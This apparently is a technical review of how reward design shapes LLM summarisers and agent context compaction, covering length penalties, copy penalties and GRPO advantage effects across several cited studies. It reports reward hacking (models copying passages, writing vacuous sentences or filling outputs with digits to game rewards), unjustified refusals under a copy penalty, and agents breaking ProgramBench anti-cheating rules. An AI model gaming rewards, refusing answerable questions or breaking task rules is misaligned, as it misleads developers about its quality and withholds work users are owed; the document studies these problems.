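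The agents worked on three benchmarks. In PaperBench they reproduce the results of machine learning papers, in ProgramBench they rebuild a program from a copy they can run but not read, and in PostTrainBench they train a small language model within ten hours. In the standard method of compaction, the agent writes its own summary and keeps only that and its general instructions. Salle and colleagues triggered compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. A lower threshold forces more compactions, and each one can lose information. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest. Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about 5 times at the lowest and 0.7 times at the highest.

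Both models' scores hardly changed across the whole range. GPT-5.4 showed no decline even in runs with 16 or more compactions. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, was more sensitive. Its PaperBench score was 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. Across all the benchmarks, its results began to decline after about 8 compactions, though its ProgramBench score stayed roughly flat. Results on PostTrainBench varied too much to support a conclusion. The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rarely compacted.

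There is therefore no single amount of history that an agent can safely lose. Salle and colleagues counted compactions, not the total information lost, and two of the models never reached a point where scores fell.

None of the four other methods tested consistently beat the standard one, and some that discarded more lowered scores. When the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score dropped from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18, while Opus 4.6 did about as well as before. Removing the agent's earlier reasoning before it summarised lowered GPT-5.4's score by the same amount but did not hurt the other two. So some bad summaries can lower benchmark scores, depending on the model working from them.

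Scores stayed flat while the summaries lost instructions. ProgramBench's instructions contain three rules against cheating, which forbid the agent from copying the original program, using the internet, or basing its work on the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, even though the prompt asked the summariser to keep constraints. Across models, the average ranged from 0.51 missing rules per summary for Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

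Salle and colleagues then rescored the runs on ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The ordinary scores stayed within 0.07 of each task's average no matter how often the agent compacted, but the new scores fell to 0.28 below average in runs with 32 or more compactions.

The evidence that agents cheated because they had forgotten the rules is weak. Runs with more compactions are also longer, so agents have more time to break a rule. In 10 of the 12 Opus 4.6 runs with violations, the agent had broken a rule before the first compaction. In runs with no violations until then, agents broke a rule after 0.6 per cent of the cases in which a summary had dropped it and 0.3 per cent of those in which a summary had kept it. This difference could easily be chance.

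Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to the benchmarks' design, in which the goal never changes, no user adds instructions later, and the agent can reread its progress in files. A summary can therefore omit most of the earlier work without much harm. The rules, however, existed only in the history, so the agent could not recover them.

The same is often true of real users' instructions. In 44 recorded coding sessions, summaries lost 6 per cent of the requirements for what to build, but 36 per cent of the instructions on how to work and 37 per cent of the limits on what to touch. Salle and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a GPT-5 agent that compacted its context scored 70.5 on a web research benchmark but 0.1 on a task whose answer depends on almost every line of the input.

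A high score on this kind of benchmark is good evidence that an agent can finish the job with the summaries it gets, but poor evidence that the summaries are good. The sample was small, with three papers, two programs and one agent framework, but a few counterexamples are enough to show that a high score does not guarantee good summaries.

The agents' summaries failed by leaving things out, and Salle and colleagues did not measure how much text the summaries copied, so none of this is evidence of copying. But a benchmark that is insensitive to summary quality hides bad summaries of every kind, possibly including copied openings. The opening of a ProgramBench history contains the task and its three rules. A summariser that copied only that opening might do quite well, because the agent could recover the rest from its files, though Salle and colleagues did not test this.

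### When copying is the right answer

Copying is a correct solution if the developer rewards only the reader's accuracy and does not care about length. In the mixed-length example, copying short inputs scores 0.90, the best result available, and rewriting them as notes loses 8 points for no benefit.

People build summarisers because length matters to them, for reasons that an average score leaves out. If copying were always acceptable, the developer could just give readers the input.

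Copying the input removes the token savings that a summary can provide. Suppose a reader answers 20 separate questions about a 10,000-token record. Reading the full record each time takes 200,000 tokens. If a summariser reads the record once and writes a 500-token note, which the reader then uses for each question, the total is about 20,500. If the summariser writes out a full copy, the total is 220,000, more than with no summariser. For a single question, even the good note saves nothing, because the summariser still has to read the whole record. Reusing stored computation for repeated text would also reduce the note's advantage.

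If an input exceeds the context limit, spending more won't make it fit. Human readers have limits too. A 10,000-token record takes about half an hour to read, and a doctor who asked for a summary presumably didn't have that much time.

Copying does the most damage when an agent compacts its history repeatedly. *What to Keep, What to Forget* predicts that errors grow faster than the number of compactions when each summary permanently replaces the history, but stay flat when the agent can recover the original text. The steady scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 fit the second prediction, since their files served as a recoverable record.

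An agent without such files depends entirely on its summaries. If the summariser copies the whole history, the agent has no space left to continue. Copying only the opening frees space, but the next history then begins with that same opening. The summariser copies it again, so each compaction erases everything the agent did after it.

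## Rewards that make length costly

Either a length penalty or a hard length limit can stop a full copy from earning the highest reward. How the penalty grows with length matters as much as its size, because it determines which length scores best and how the reward fails if the penalty is badly set.

### A constant price per token

*SUMONE* charges the same amount for every token of a summary. Its summariser, a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, condenses the older part of an agent's history. To score a summary, the training program splits that history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them at random. A frozen 9-billion-parameter model tries to rewrite the hidden blocks from the summary and the remaining text. Another model then judges how much of each block it recovered (recall) and how much of what it wrote was correct (precision). The reward is

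$$R(S) = Q(S) - \lambda\,\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

where $Q$ is the average of recall plus precision, so it runs from 0 to 2, and $L_{\max}$ is the summary budget.

The denominator of the length penalty affects which passages are worth including. Dividing by a fixed budget gives each token the same penalty for every input. Dividing by the input's length, as in the invented example, gives each token a smaller penalty when the input is longer. At the same λ, the penalty per summary token for a 10,000-token record is then a twenty-fifth of that for a 400-token record.

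The best λ in *SUMONE* was 0.1. At that value, halving a summary that fills the budget adds 0.05 to the reward, the same as raising recall and precision by 2.5 percentage points each. This is a small penalty on length, but doubling λ lowered the agent's score on DeepSearchQA, a web research benchmark, from 0.48 to 0.45, and its score on a test of long-term memory from 0.47 to 0.38. At a λ of 0.01, summaries grew longer without a proportionate gain.

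The agent scored 0.52 on DeepSearchQA with its full history, at 17 cents per question, and 0.48 with the trained summariser, at 3.8 cents. On a set of software repair tasks, it solved 63 per cent with its full history and 59 per cent with the summariser, at a quarter of the cost. When the same small model wrote the summaries with the same prompt but no training, the agent scored only 0.29 on DeepSearchQA and solved 51 per cent of the repair tasks.

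Training made the summaries longer, though. Their length ratio rose from 0.08 to 0.10 on web research and from 0.23 to 0.31 on software repair. The length penalty limited this growth while training improved the content. The results can't show that the penalty prevented copying, because the prompt also told the model to stay within a token budget and not to include the removed text verbatim.

### A penalty that starts above a target

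*Scaling Up Large Language Models Serving Systems for Semantic Job Search* (Behdin, Song et al., 2025) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter summariser that shortens job advertisements for LinkedIn's search system. A smaller ranking model reads each shortened advertisement together with a user's query and estimates the probability that they match. The further this estimate is from the one the ranking model makes with the full text, the less reward the summariser gets. Without a length penalty, a perfect copy would get the highest possible reward, because the two estimates would be identical.

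The researchers tried two penalties. With $r$ as the length ratio, $\tau$ as a target ratio and $w$ as a weight, they are

$$P_1 = -w\left(\frac{r-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)^2 \text{ if } r > \tau, \text{ otherwise } 0 \qquad\qquad P_2 = -w\,r^2$$

$P_1$ also exempts advertisements shorter than 256 tokens. The target was a third of the original length, so $P_1$ penalises only summaries longer than that, while $P_2$ applies at every length.

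A squared penalty rises faster with length near a full copy than among short notes. Under $P_2$, one more token adds about 14 times as much penalty at a ratio of 1 as at a ratio of 0.07. Behdin and colleagues say they squared the penalty to minimise the expected overshoot, but strictly speaking, an unsquared penalty on length above the target does that. Squaring concentrates the pressure on the largest overshoots, which suits a system whose speed suffers most from very long texts.

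The table shows some of the results. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, and GSPO is another variant. The length figures are for the longest advertisements, but the figures for typical ones were similar.

| Training | Penalty | Weight | Reduction in length | Change in ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | None | – | 52% | −2.5% |
| GRPO | None | 0 | 52% | −1.8% |
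| Dr. GRPO | None | 0 | 66% | −1.0% |
| Dr. GRPO | Above target | 0.1 | 84% | −1.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | Above target | 1 | 92% | −2.0% |
| Dr. GRPO | Above target | 10 | 94% | −2.4% |
| Dr. GRPO | Every length | 10 | 98% | −3.9% |
| GSPO | Every length | 0.4 | 93% | −2.0% |

The rows with a weight of zero are evidence against the simple argument that a summariser will copy its input if length is not penalised. The reward favoured a full copy, yet the summaries stayed at half the original length or less. The starting model already wrote summaries of about that length, so training may never have sampled anything close to a copy. Much of a job advertisement may also have no effect on the ranking model's output, in which case longer summaries would have earned little extra reward.

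With a target of one-third, $P_1$ should have produced a reduction of about 67 per cent, but at higher weights it produced 84 to 94 per cent. Behdin and colleagues argue that the summariser learns to stay safely below the target because a summary slightly over it can score much worse than one under it. This can be the whole explanation only if lengths varied a great deal between samples, because a ratio of 0.2 is already well below the target and the summaries went down to about 0.06. If the summariser could control its length exactly, the best length would be slightly above the target, where the squared penalty is still close to zero. Training it to shorten overlong summaries may also have shortened all the others.

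Most of the summaries were well-formed prose. Terse notes appeared only at high weights, perhaps because the ranking model had been trained on complete advertisements and handled ordinary sentences best. Ranking quality almost always dropped steeply when length was cut by more than 93 to 95 per cent. LinkedIn chose the GSPO version in the last row. The shorter texts, together with some pruning of the ranking model, raised the number of advertisements one processor could score per second from 330 to 1,530.

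### A requested length

*Cmprsr* lets the user ask for a particular length ratio, $r_T$. Its reward adds a quality score to the term

$$R_{\text{len}} = 1 - \max(0,\ r - r_T)$$

There is no length penalty up to the requested ratio, and above it each extra 0.1 in the ratio lowers the reward by 0.1. This abrupt change makes the requested ratio the best length whenever a little more text would improve quality by less than the added penalty. LinkedIn's squared penalty has no such abrupt change, so it defines the target less sharply.

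*Cmprsr* follows length requests closely. When asked to cut meeting transcripts to half their length, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model cut them to 0.29 of the original length, and the trained model to 0.53. Training made these texts longer because the quality score favoured more text and the length term allowed it. The reader's score on questions about the transcripts rose from 0.22 to 0.43. When the request was for a tenth of the length, training lowered the ratio from 0.17 to 0.10, and the reader's score rose slightly, from 0.17 to 0.20.

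Cutting a text to the requested length is harmful if that length doesn't suit the text. School mathematics problems are only a few sentences long, and most of the words matter. When asked to cut them to a tenth of their length, the untrained model kept 46 per cent of the text, and the reader solved 67 per cent of the problems. *Cmprsr* kept 13 per cent of the text, and the reader solved 13 per cent of the problems.

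A target can also penalise summaries for being too short. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to summarise groups of news articles or scientific abstracts. In initial trials, some summaries ran to five times the desired length. The researchers added a reward based on the distance from a target length $L^*$, which they set using a small validation set:

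$$R_{\text{len}} = \exp\left(-\frac{\big||S| - L^*\big|}{L^*}\right)$$

A summary of the target length scores 1, one of half that length scores 0.61, one of twice that length scores 0.37, and one of five times that length scores 0.02. An empty summary also scores 0.37, so the other parts of the reward have to rule out empty output. Li and colleagues compared counting sentences with counting tokens and found that tokens gave much better control of length. A sentence count leaves the summariser free to write longer sentences. A target that penalises short summaries as well as long ones rewards padding when an input needs less text than usual.

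The blog post *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes a small Qwen model that was rewarded only for writing close to 20 characters. The model soon filled its limit of 256 tokens with random numbers, likely because the reward counted characters while the limit counted tokens. For this model, a digit is one token and one character, while a token of English prose averages about four characters. If the model was going to use all 256 tokens, digits brought it much closer to the target than words would. Once the model was filling the limit with digits, all the samples for a prompt had the same length, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped.

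### A hard budget

A hard budget sets no price below the limit and allows nothing above it. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, use this formulation for agents that compress their context repeatedly. When the context exceeds $B$ tokens, a compressor $C$ replaces it with a text $c$, and the aim is

$$\max_{C}\ \mathbb{E}[\text{task reward}] \quad\text{subject to}\quad |c| \le B$$

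Min and colleagues improve the compressor's instructions without changing its weights, but the same objective could be used in training. Copying the opening of an input meets the length limit as well as writing a careful note does.

How the developer enforces the limit also matters. If software cuts off an overlong summary at the limit, a summariser that copies from the top and never stops still gets full credit for the opening. Giving overlong summaries a fixed low score instead means the summariser has to learn to finish in time. OpenAI's 2019 experiment used a similar penalty, a score of −1 for summaries without a line break in the right place.

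An average score is a poor guide to choosing $B$, because a budget that looks adequate for most inputs can still remove something essential from a few. Min and colleagues ran two models three times each on 90 tasks involving simulated phone and computer apps. As they reduced the context limit, agents needed more steps, and the share of tasks solved in all three runs fell much faster than the share solved at least once. To find out which compressions caused this, the researchers restarted agents from the same point with and without the compressed text, nine times each. Of 197 compressions, 151 made the rest of the task longer, but only 12 added more than five steps and only 11 reduced the chance of success by more than half.

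### A price that adjusts itself

A developer may know what average length is affordable but not which λ will produce it. Training can find the price by raising λ while summaries are too long on average and lowering it when they are too short:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{\ell} - b)\big)$$

Here $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length ratio in the latest batch, $b$ is the desired average, and η sets the speed of adjustment. This is the standard method of Lagrange multipliers, which turns a constraint into a penalty. Unlike a hard budget, it controls only the average, so a complicated record can have a longer note if simple records have shorter ones.

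Sometimes no fixed length penalty gives the desired average length. In the larger version of the invented example, the best choice switches from a 1,000-token text to a 200-token note when λ rises above 0.125. If the developer wants an average of 600 tokens and all inputs are alike, λ will move back and forth around 0.125, and the summaries may jump between the two lengths. Varied inputs should reduce the problem, because they will switch at different values of λ.

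The constraint can also apply to quality instead of length. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CoACT*, state the goal for a coding agent as using the fewest tokens while solving almost as many tasks as it would without compression:

$$\min_{C}\ \text{Tokens}(C) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{Solved}(C) \ge \text{Solved}(\text{no compression}) - \epsilon$$

This form suits a user who can say how much accuracy they are willing to lose but has no target length in mind. The reward would then include an adjustable penalty for lost accuracy, which would rise whenever the agent solved too few tasks.

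### What happens without the length term

Chen and colleagues train a compressor for the files and command outputs that a coding agent reads. In practice, they use selected examples instead of reinforcement learning and don't adjust a length penalty. A larger model writes eight shortened versions of each output. The researchers keep a version if the agent's next action after reading it resembles the one it would have taken after reading the full text. They then train the compressor on up to four of the shortest versions that pass. If none passes, they train it on the full text, so it learns to leave some outputs unchanged.

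Removing one selection rule at a time shows what the preference for short versions contributes. The agent, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, attempted the same 200 software repair tasks each time.

| Training examples for the compressor | Tokens per task (millions) | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No compressor | 3.80 | 57.0% |
| Random versions | 2.79 | 58.0% |
| Shortest versions, without the action check | 2.61 | 50.0% |
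| Versions that pass the action check, of any length | 2.93 | 61.0% |
| Shortest versions that pass the action check | 2.43 | 60.5% |

The preference for short versions reduced token use by 17 per cent, with one fewer solved task in 200, a difference that could easily be chance. Nearly two-thirds of the total saving remained without this preference, because the larger model was already compressing when it wrote the candidates. As in LinkedIn's result with a weight of zero, removing the length term when the starting texts are short makes them longer but does not turn them into copies.

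A much larger reduction occurred in a system whose reward had no length term. Tang, Liu and Sarabi (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, trained a model to keep a running memory while reading scientific papers in sections. A frozen reader uses the memory to identify methods, tasks and datasets in each section. The reward measures only how much each rewrite of the memory helps the reader with the current and later sections. The average memory was 78.7 per cent shorter after training, falling from 202 tokens to 43. Memories were limited to 256 tokens, but the same limit applied before training, so it doesn't explain the reduction.

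The most likely cause is that unnecessary notes misled the reader. Its score for identifying these items fell slightly from 40.0 with no memory to 37.8 with the longer notes in the untrained model's memory, but rose to 51.3 with the trained model's memory. Precision, the share of reported items that were correct, rose from 27.8 to 44.2 per cent. Deleting a note that prompts false reports raises the reward, so the reward favours brevity even without an explicit length penalty.

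The training formula may also have helped, because it averages over the tokens in each rewrite and so reinforces each token of a short, successful rewrite more strongly than each token of a long one. Tang and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate these causes. When they used the trained model on website privacy policies, which have more to record, the memory shrank by only 30 per cent.

### Agents that learn to summarise from task success alone

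Composer, a coding model from Cursor, writes its own summary at each compaction. *Training Composer for longer horizons* (Cassano and Rush) describes no length penalty and no separate score for these summaries. Training applies the reward for the finished task to every token the model wrote along the way, including the summaries.

Composer's summaries average about 1,000 tokens, while a carefully written compaction prompt produced summaries of more than 5,000 tokens on the same kind of task. According to Cassano and Rush, Composer's own summaries also halved the performance loss from compaction. In one case, the model worked for 170 turns on getting the video game Doom to run on a simulated processor, and reduced more than 100,000 tokens of history to about 1,000.

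The context limit penalises long summaries, because every token of the summary takes up space the agent could use for work. Suppose compaction happens at 40,000 tokens and the agent has 350,000 tokens of work left. The table shows how many times the agent would have to fill its context, ignoring the instructions and other fixed text.

| Summary length | Space for work after each compaction | Times the context fills |
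|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39,000 | 9 |
| 5,000 | 35,000 | 10 |
| 39,000 | 1,000 | 350 |

An agent that writes a near-copy of its history will rarely finish the task and earn the reward. But a 5,000-token summary leaves only slightly less space than a 1,000-token one, and if the task fits into the remaining space, the summary's length doesn't affect the reward at all. The context limit therefore explains why Composer avoids copying much better than it explains why its summaries are so short. The prompts probably account for some of the difference in length. Composer's prompt is little more than "Please summarize the conversation", while the other runs to thousands of tokens and specifies nearly a dozen sections. Cassano and Rush don't report the length of Composer's summaries before training, so their figures can't show that training shortened them.

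*CompactionRL* reports that its summaries got longer during training. This system also rewards only the finished task. Its larger model has a context of about 80,000 tokens and compacts when fewer than 10,240 are left, at most three times per task. No response can exceed 10,240 tokens, so a summary can be at most about 15 per cent as long as a full history, which rules out a complete copy.

Within that limit, lengthening each summary from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens would use an extra 27,000 tokens over three compactions, only about a tenth of the agent's total space. The agent would lose reward only on tasks that needed that space, so a reward based on task success should favour longer summaries as long as the extra detail helps.

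An ablation in *CompactionRL* supports this. The summaries grew steadily when training updated the model on them as well as on its other actions, and shrank when training left them out of the update. The version with longer summaries solved 66.4 per cent of software repair tasks and 26.2 per cent of tasks in a command-line benchmark, compared with 64.5 and 21.7 per cent for the other version, so the added length seems to have been useful. The paper doesn't measure how much of the added text was copied, although its prompt includes an instruction to preserve exact commands and error messages where they matter.

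Training therefore does put some pressure on length in these systems, because the finite context and the cap on each response penalise summaries, but only very long ones. A summariser whose reader answers questions about one document would not face this pressure, because there is no later work to leave room for.

### Why a tiny price can push hard

GRPO interacts with a length price in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose all the summaries in a group let the reader answer equally well, so that each has reward $a - \lambda \ell_i$, where $a$ is the shared accuracy and $\ell_i$ the summary's length ratio. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives

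$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{-\lambda(\ell_i - \bar{\ell})}{\lambda\,\sigma_\ell} = -\frac{\ell_i - \bar{\ell}}{\sigma_\ell}$$

where $\sigma_\ell$ is the standard deviation of the lengths. The price λ has cancelled. If four equally accurate summaries have 160, 200, 200 and 240 tokens, the shortest gets an advantage of +1.41 and the longest −1.41, whether λ is 0.001 or 10. That is as strong as the push the copy received earlier for three more right answers out of 50. Many implementations, including *SUMONE*'s, add a tiny constant to the denominator, which weakens the push only when the differences in reward are about as small as the constant.

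Shortening is harmless if tied summaries are equally good, but they may have tied only because the test missed a difference. Suppose half the notes in every group include a line about a drug allergy and are otherwise identical to the rest. The line adds 0.01 to the length ratio. In one group out of ten, a question is about the allergy, and the line raises accuracy by 0.05. With λ at 0.1, the line adds 0.001 to the length penalty and an average of 0.005 to accuracy, so it is well worth including.

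Training would keep the line if advantages were not divided by the standard deviation, but the division gives every group equal weight. The one group with a question about the allergy gives the line an advantage of +1, and the nine others give it −1, so training removes it. In this simplified case, a detail survives only if it affects the score in more than half the groups, however small λ is. Real summaries differ in other ways that affect accuracy, which increases the standard deviation and weakens the pressure for brevity. The problem should be worst when the reader answers only a few questions or the reward is either success or failure, because ties are then common. *SUMONE*'s judge gives graded scores, so exact ties are probably rarer there.

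The cancellation also makes adjusting the length penalty less effective. If summaries become too short and λ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, groups whose summaries are all equally accurate still push the model towards brevity as strongly as before. This push stops only when λ reaches zero.

Dr. GRPO avoids this because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A penalty that applies only above a target length also helps, because once every summary in a group is below the target, none is penalised and equally accurate summaries all get an advantage of zero. *CompactionRL* uses PPO, which estimates advantages with a separate network instead of comparing summaries within a group.

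### Summaries that become too short

Ties also occur when every summary fails. If the reader can't answer any question about a difficult input, or the summariser writes poor notes early in training, the summaries' rewards differ only in the length penalty. GRPO then favours the shortest summary at full strength, and the notes may shrink towards empty before the summariser has learned what to put in them. In the invented example, an empty note becomes the best answer only when λ exceeds 5.9, but training could drift towards empty notes at a much lower λ.

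One precaution is to introduce the length penalty only after the reader's accuracy has risen. Another is to apply it only to summaries that pass a quality check, as Chen and colleagues do when they select examples. When they left out that check and chose the compressor's training texts purely for brevity, the agent solved fewer tasks and even used more tokens.

Shortening a text can increase total token use if it removes information the agent needs. Chen and colleagues also tested LLMLingua-2, an existing compressor that scores each token and deletes the low-scoring ones until the text reaches a set compression ratio. With it, the Qwen agent took 195 steps per task instead of 93, probably because it had to look up what the compressor had deleted. Total use rose from 3.8 to 10.3 million tokens per task, and the share of tasks solved fell from 57 to 50 per cent. Under a penalty based only on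 the length of each compressed text, this would have counted as a saving.

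## Rewards that give no credit for copied text

A length penalty is the same for a copied sentence and a rewritten one of equal length, so it can't stop a summariser from copying short passages. The reward can instead penalise copied text directly, or give it no credit. Pham and colleagues provide the most detailed test of this idea, on the related task of writing long answers to questions using retrieved passages. Unlike summaries, these answers don't have to be much shorter than the source.

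### Why a faithfulness reward favours copying

The usual faithfulness reward is the share of an answer's sentences that an automatic checker finds supported by the passages. Suppose an answer has $n$ sentences, of which $n_c$ are copied and $n_a$ are *authored*, meaning the model worded them itself. If the checker accepts a share $s_c$ of the copied sentences and a share $s_a$ of the authored ones, it accepts $n_c s_c + n_a s_a$ sentences in total. Dividing by $n$, and writing $\rho = n_c/n$ for the share of sentences that are copied, gives

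$$R = (1-\rho)\,s_a + \rho\,s_c = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

If the checker accepts copied sentences more often than sentences the model writes itself, replacing one of the model's sentences with a copied one raises the expected reward without making the model's own sentences more reliable.

For every model and dataset that Pham and colleagues sampled, the checker rejected sentences the model wrote itself more often than sentences it copied. On ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers, it rejected 15.3 per cent of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself before training and 4.2 per cent of those it copied. At these rates, an answer with no copied sentences would score 0.847 on average and a fully copied one 0.958. Even without training, picking the highest-scoring of eight sampled answers increased copying for every model and dataset.

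The checker's higher scores for copied sentences are at least partly justified. People who labelled more than 131,000 sentences from another dataset found errors in 12.2 per cent of the authored sentences and 1.9 per cent of the copied ones. Someone who only wanted true statements would have reason to welcome copying, but training on this reward also changed what the answers contained.

### What happened when copying was penalised

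The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's results on ASQA after several kinds of training. A *vacuous* sentence is one the checker accepts from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The vacuous column gives the share of supported authored sentences that are vacuous. Exact match is the share of short reference answers that appear in the text.

| Training | Copy share | Reward | Exact match | Words | Refusals | Vacuous |
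|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 6.1% | 21.5% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 39.2% | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 14.7% | 28.5% |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 11.8% | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 64.5% | 67.4% |

Plain GRPO nearly doubled the copy share and cut answers to about 14 words. Four-fifths of the answers contained no authored sentence. Copying alone doesn't explain a reward of 98.9, since a fully copied answer would average only about 95.8 at the original acceptance rates. The model probably gained the rest by writing one safe sentence and stopping. Reward rose, but the fall in exact match shows that the answers lost much of their content.

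The KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but answers became shorter and emptier, and refusals more than doubled. The copy penalty subtracted λ times the copy share from the reward. Pham and colleagues set λ to 0.071, the gap $s_c - s_a$ in the model's own training samples, so that a copied sentence would score no higher than an authored one. Copying fell sharply, but the model declined to answer almost two-thirds of the questions.

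In a typical refusal, the model wrote that the passages did not contain the answer. Such a sentence copies nothing, and the checker probably accepted most of the refusals, since the average reward could hardly have reached 92.0 otherwise. Across all the models and test sets, 47 per cent of the refusals after training with the copy penalty were unjustified, because the passages answered the question at least in part.

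The copy penalty had a different effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over five test sets, refusals rose only from 4.7 to 7.0 per cent, and supported authored sentences per answer rose from 1.06 to 1.41. But answers shrank from 50 to 40 words, and exact match on ASQA fell from 35 to 28. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the difference between the models could be chance.

Plain GRPO also affected the two models differently. Llama's copy share fell from 45.5 to 4.6 per cent because the model learned to write sentences such as "A film was made." Its reward reached 99.8 and its exact match fell to 0.5. A faithfulness reward favours any sentence the checker is unlikely to reject, whether or not it is copied, and the two models learned to write different kinds.

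Pham and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the higher-reward answer in each pair of existing answers. The copy share rose to 53.4 per cent. It still rose to 44.9 per cent when they used only pairs whose two answers copied almost equally.

### Giving credit to individual sentences

Part of the problem is that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. As a result, in samples from the untrained models, the training signal barely distinguished copied sentences from *grounded* ones, which are authored, supported and not vacuous. Of the sentences whose probability GRPO would have changed, it would have given a positive weight to 72.0 per cent of the copied ones and 75.5 per cent of the grounded ones.

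Pham and colleagues propose *Authored-Sentence Credit*, which changes both the reward and the advantage. Each sentence has to pass three tests:

1. Less than half of its words lie in verbatim matches of at least five words with the passages.
2. The checker does not accept it when given only the question.
3. The checker accepts it when given the passages.

A sentence that fails any test gets zero credit. One that passes all three gets credit according to the probability $p$ that the checker assigns to its being supported. With the threshold at one half, the formula simplifies to

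$$r_s = 1 + \log_2 p$$

The credit is 0 at a probability of 0.5, about 0.58 at 0.75, and 1 at certainty.

The method then applies GRPO's formula to the credits of all sentences in the group of sampled answers, instead of to whole-answer rewards. Pham and colleagues give an example with two answers. Answer A has two grounded sentences and a copied one, so its ordinary reward is 1. Answer B has two grounded sentences and an unsupported one, so its ordinary reward is ⅔. If the checker is certain about every supported sentence, the advantages are as follows.

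| Sentence | GRPO | Authored-Sentence Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A, each grounded sentence | +1 | +0.71 |
| Answer A, copied sentence | +1 | −1.41 |
| Answer B, each grounded sentence | −1 | +0.71 |
| Answer B, unsupported sentence | −1 | −1.41 |

GRPO reinforces the copied sentence in A and discourages the two good sentences in B. The sentence-level method reinforces all four good sentences and discourages the other two. A sentence that fails a test always has the lowest advantage in its group, so training never reinforces it directly.

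The researchers trained four models and tested each on five datasets. In the median case, the share of authored sentences that were unsupported fell by 38 per cent, according to a judge model not used in training, and the number of supported authored sentences rose by 46 per cent. For Qwen3.5-9B, the average copy share across the five datasets fell from 28 to 22 per cent and the vacuous share from 28 to 13 per cent. Its exact match on ASQA stayed about the same. People also checked one authored sentence per answer to 250 questions, without knowing which model wrote it. They found 33.2 per cent unsupported before training and 24.8 per cent after.

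The answers as a whole were not clearly better than the untrained models' answers. They won 51.0 and 49.1 per cent of comparisons scored by two judge models, counting each tie as half a win. People preferred them in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained models' answers in 12, with the rest tied. But models trained with the KL penalty or the copy penalty gave answers that both judge models rated worse than the untrained models' answers, so avoiding a loss of quality was an improvement on those two methods.

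Removing parts of the method brought the earlier problems back. Without the copy test, Qwen3.5-9B copied more than it had before training. Without the vacuity test, vacuous sentences became more common, and the error rate on one dataset rose from 3.7 to 7.5 per cent. With neither test and full credit for every supported sentence, the models copied more than their starting versions on every dataset. Scoring sentences separately was therefore not enough to prevent copying; the reward also had to deny credit to copied sentences.

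### Would this work for summaries?

Authored-Sentence Credit doesn't limit length, so a summariser would also need a length penalty. Without one, a model could paraphrase every sentence of a patient record and pass all three tests on each sentence without making the record any shorter. Qwen3.5-9B's answers became about 12 per cent longer on average, which was useful for answering questions but would be a drawback in a summariser.

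The copy test also penalises some text that should stay verbatim. If the record contained the sentence "Take 25 mg of metoprolol twice daily with food", copying it would earn no reward, the same as getting the dose wrong. A summariser can copy short strings into a reworded sentence without penalty, because the test ignores matches of fewer than five words, but it can't do the same with a line of code or a long list of allergies. Pham and colleagues say that ordinary faithfulness rewards already suit applications that want verbatim quotation.

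Some summarisers write before anyone has asked a question, so the vacuity test has no question to compare against. A developer could try a description of the document instead, such as "a patient's medical record", to catch sentences like "The patient received treatment." Nobody appears to have tested this.

A downstream reward also makes it harder to credit individual sentences, because the reader's score applies to the whole summary, whereas a checker can assess each sentence separately. To measure what one sentence contributes, the developer would have to remove it and run the reader again. This would take a lot of compute and could undervalue facts that appear in two sentences.

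The copy test misses close paraphrases, and the checker is more likely to accept them than looser ones. It accepted 91 per cent of the authored sentences most similar to the passages and 75 per cent of the least similar. Training could therefore have pushed models towards near-copies, but near-copies became less common in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

### Lighter penalties

Simpler designs leave GRPO's advantages alone and add a term to the reward. Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite sentences in simpler language. Their reward starts with SARI, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the words a model adds, deletes and keeps match a reference simplification. With $X$ as the original sentence, $Y$ as the model's output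 and $Z$ as the reference, the reward is

$$R = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{SARI}}{100} - P_{\text{copy}}\right) P_{\text{len}}, \qquad P_{\text{copy}} = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if } Y = X \text{ and } Y \ne Z \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$P_{\text{len}}$ reduces the reward for outputs much longer than the reference. SARI scores in this study averaged between 42 and 51 out of 100, or 0.42 to 0.51, so subtracting 0.5 for an exact copy would leave little or no reward. This copy penalty sensibly doesn't apply when the reference itself leaves the sentence unchanged. But changing a single word avoids the penalty, and a sampled copy of a long input would often contain a small error that has the same effect.

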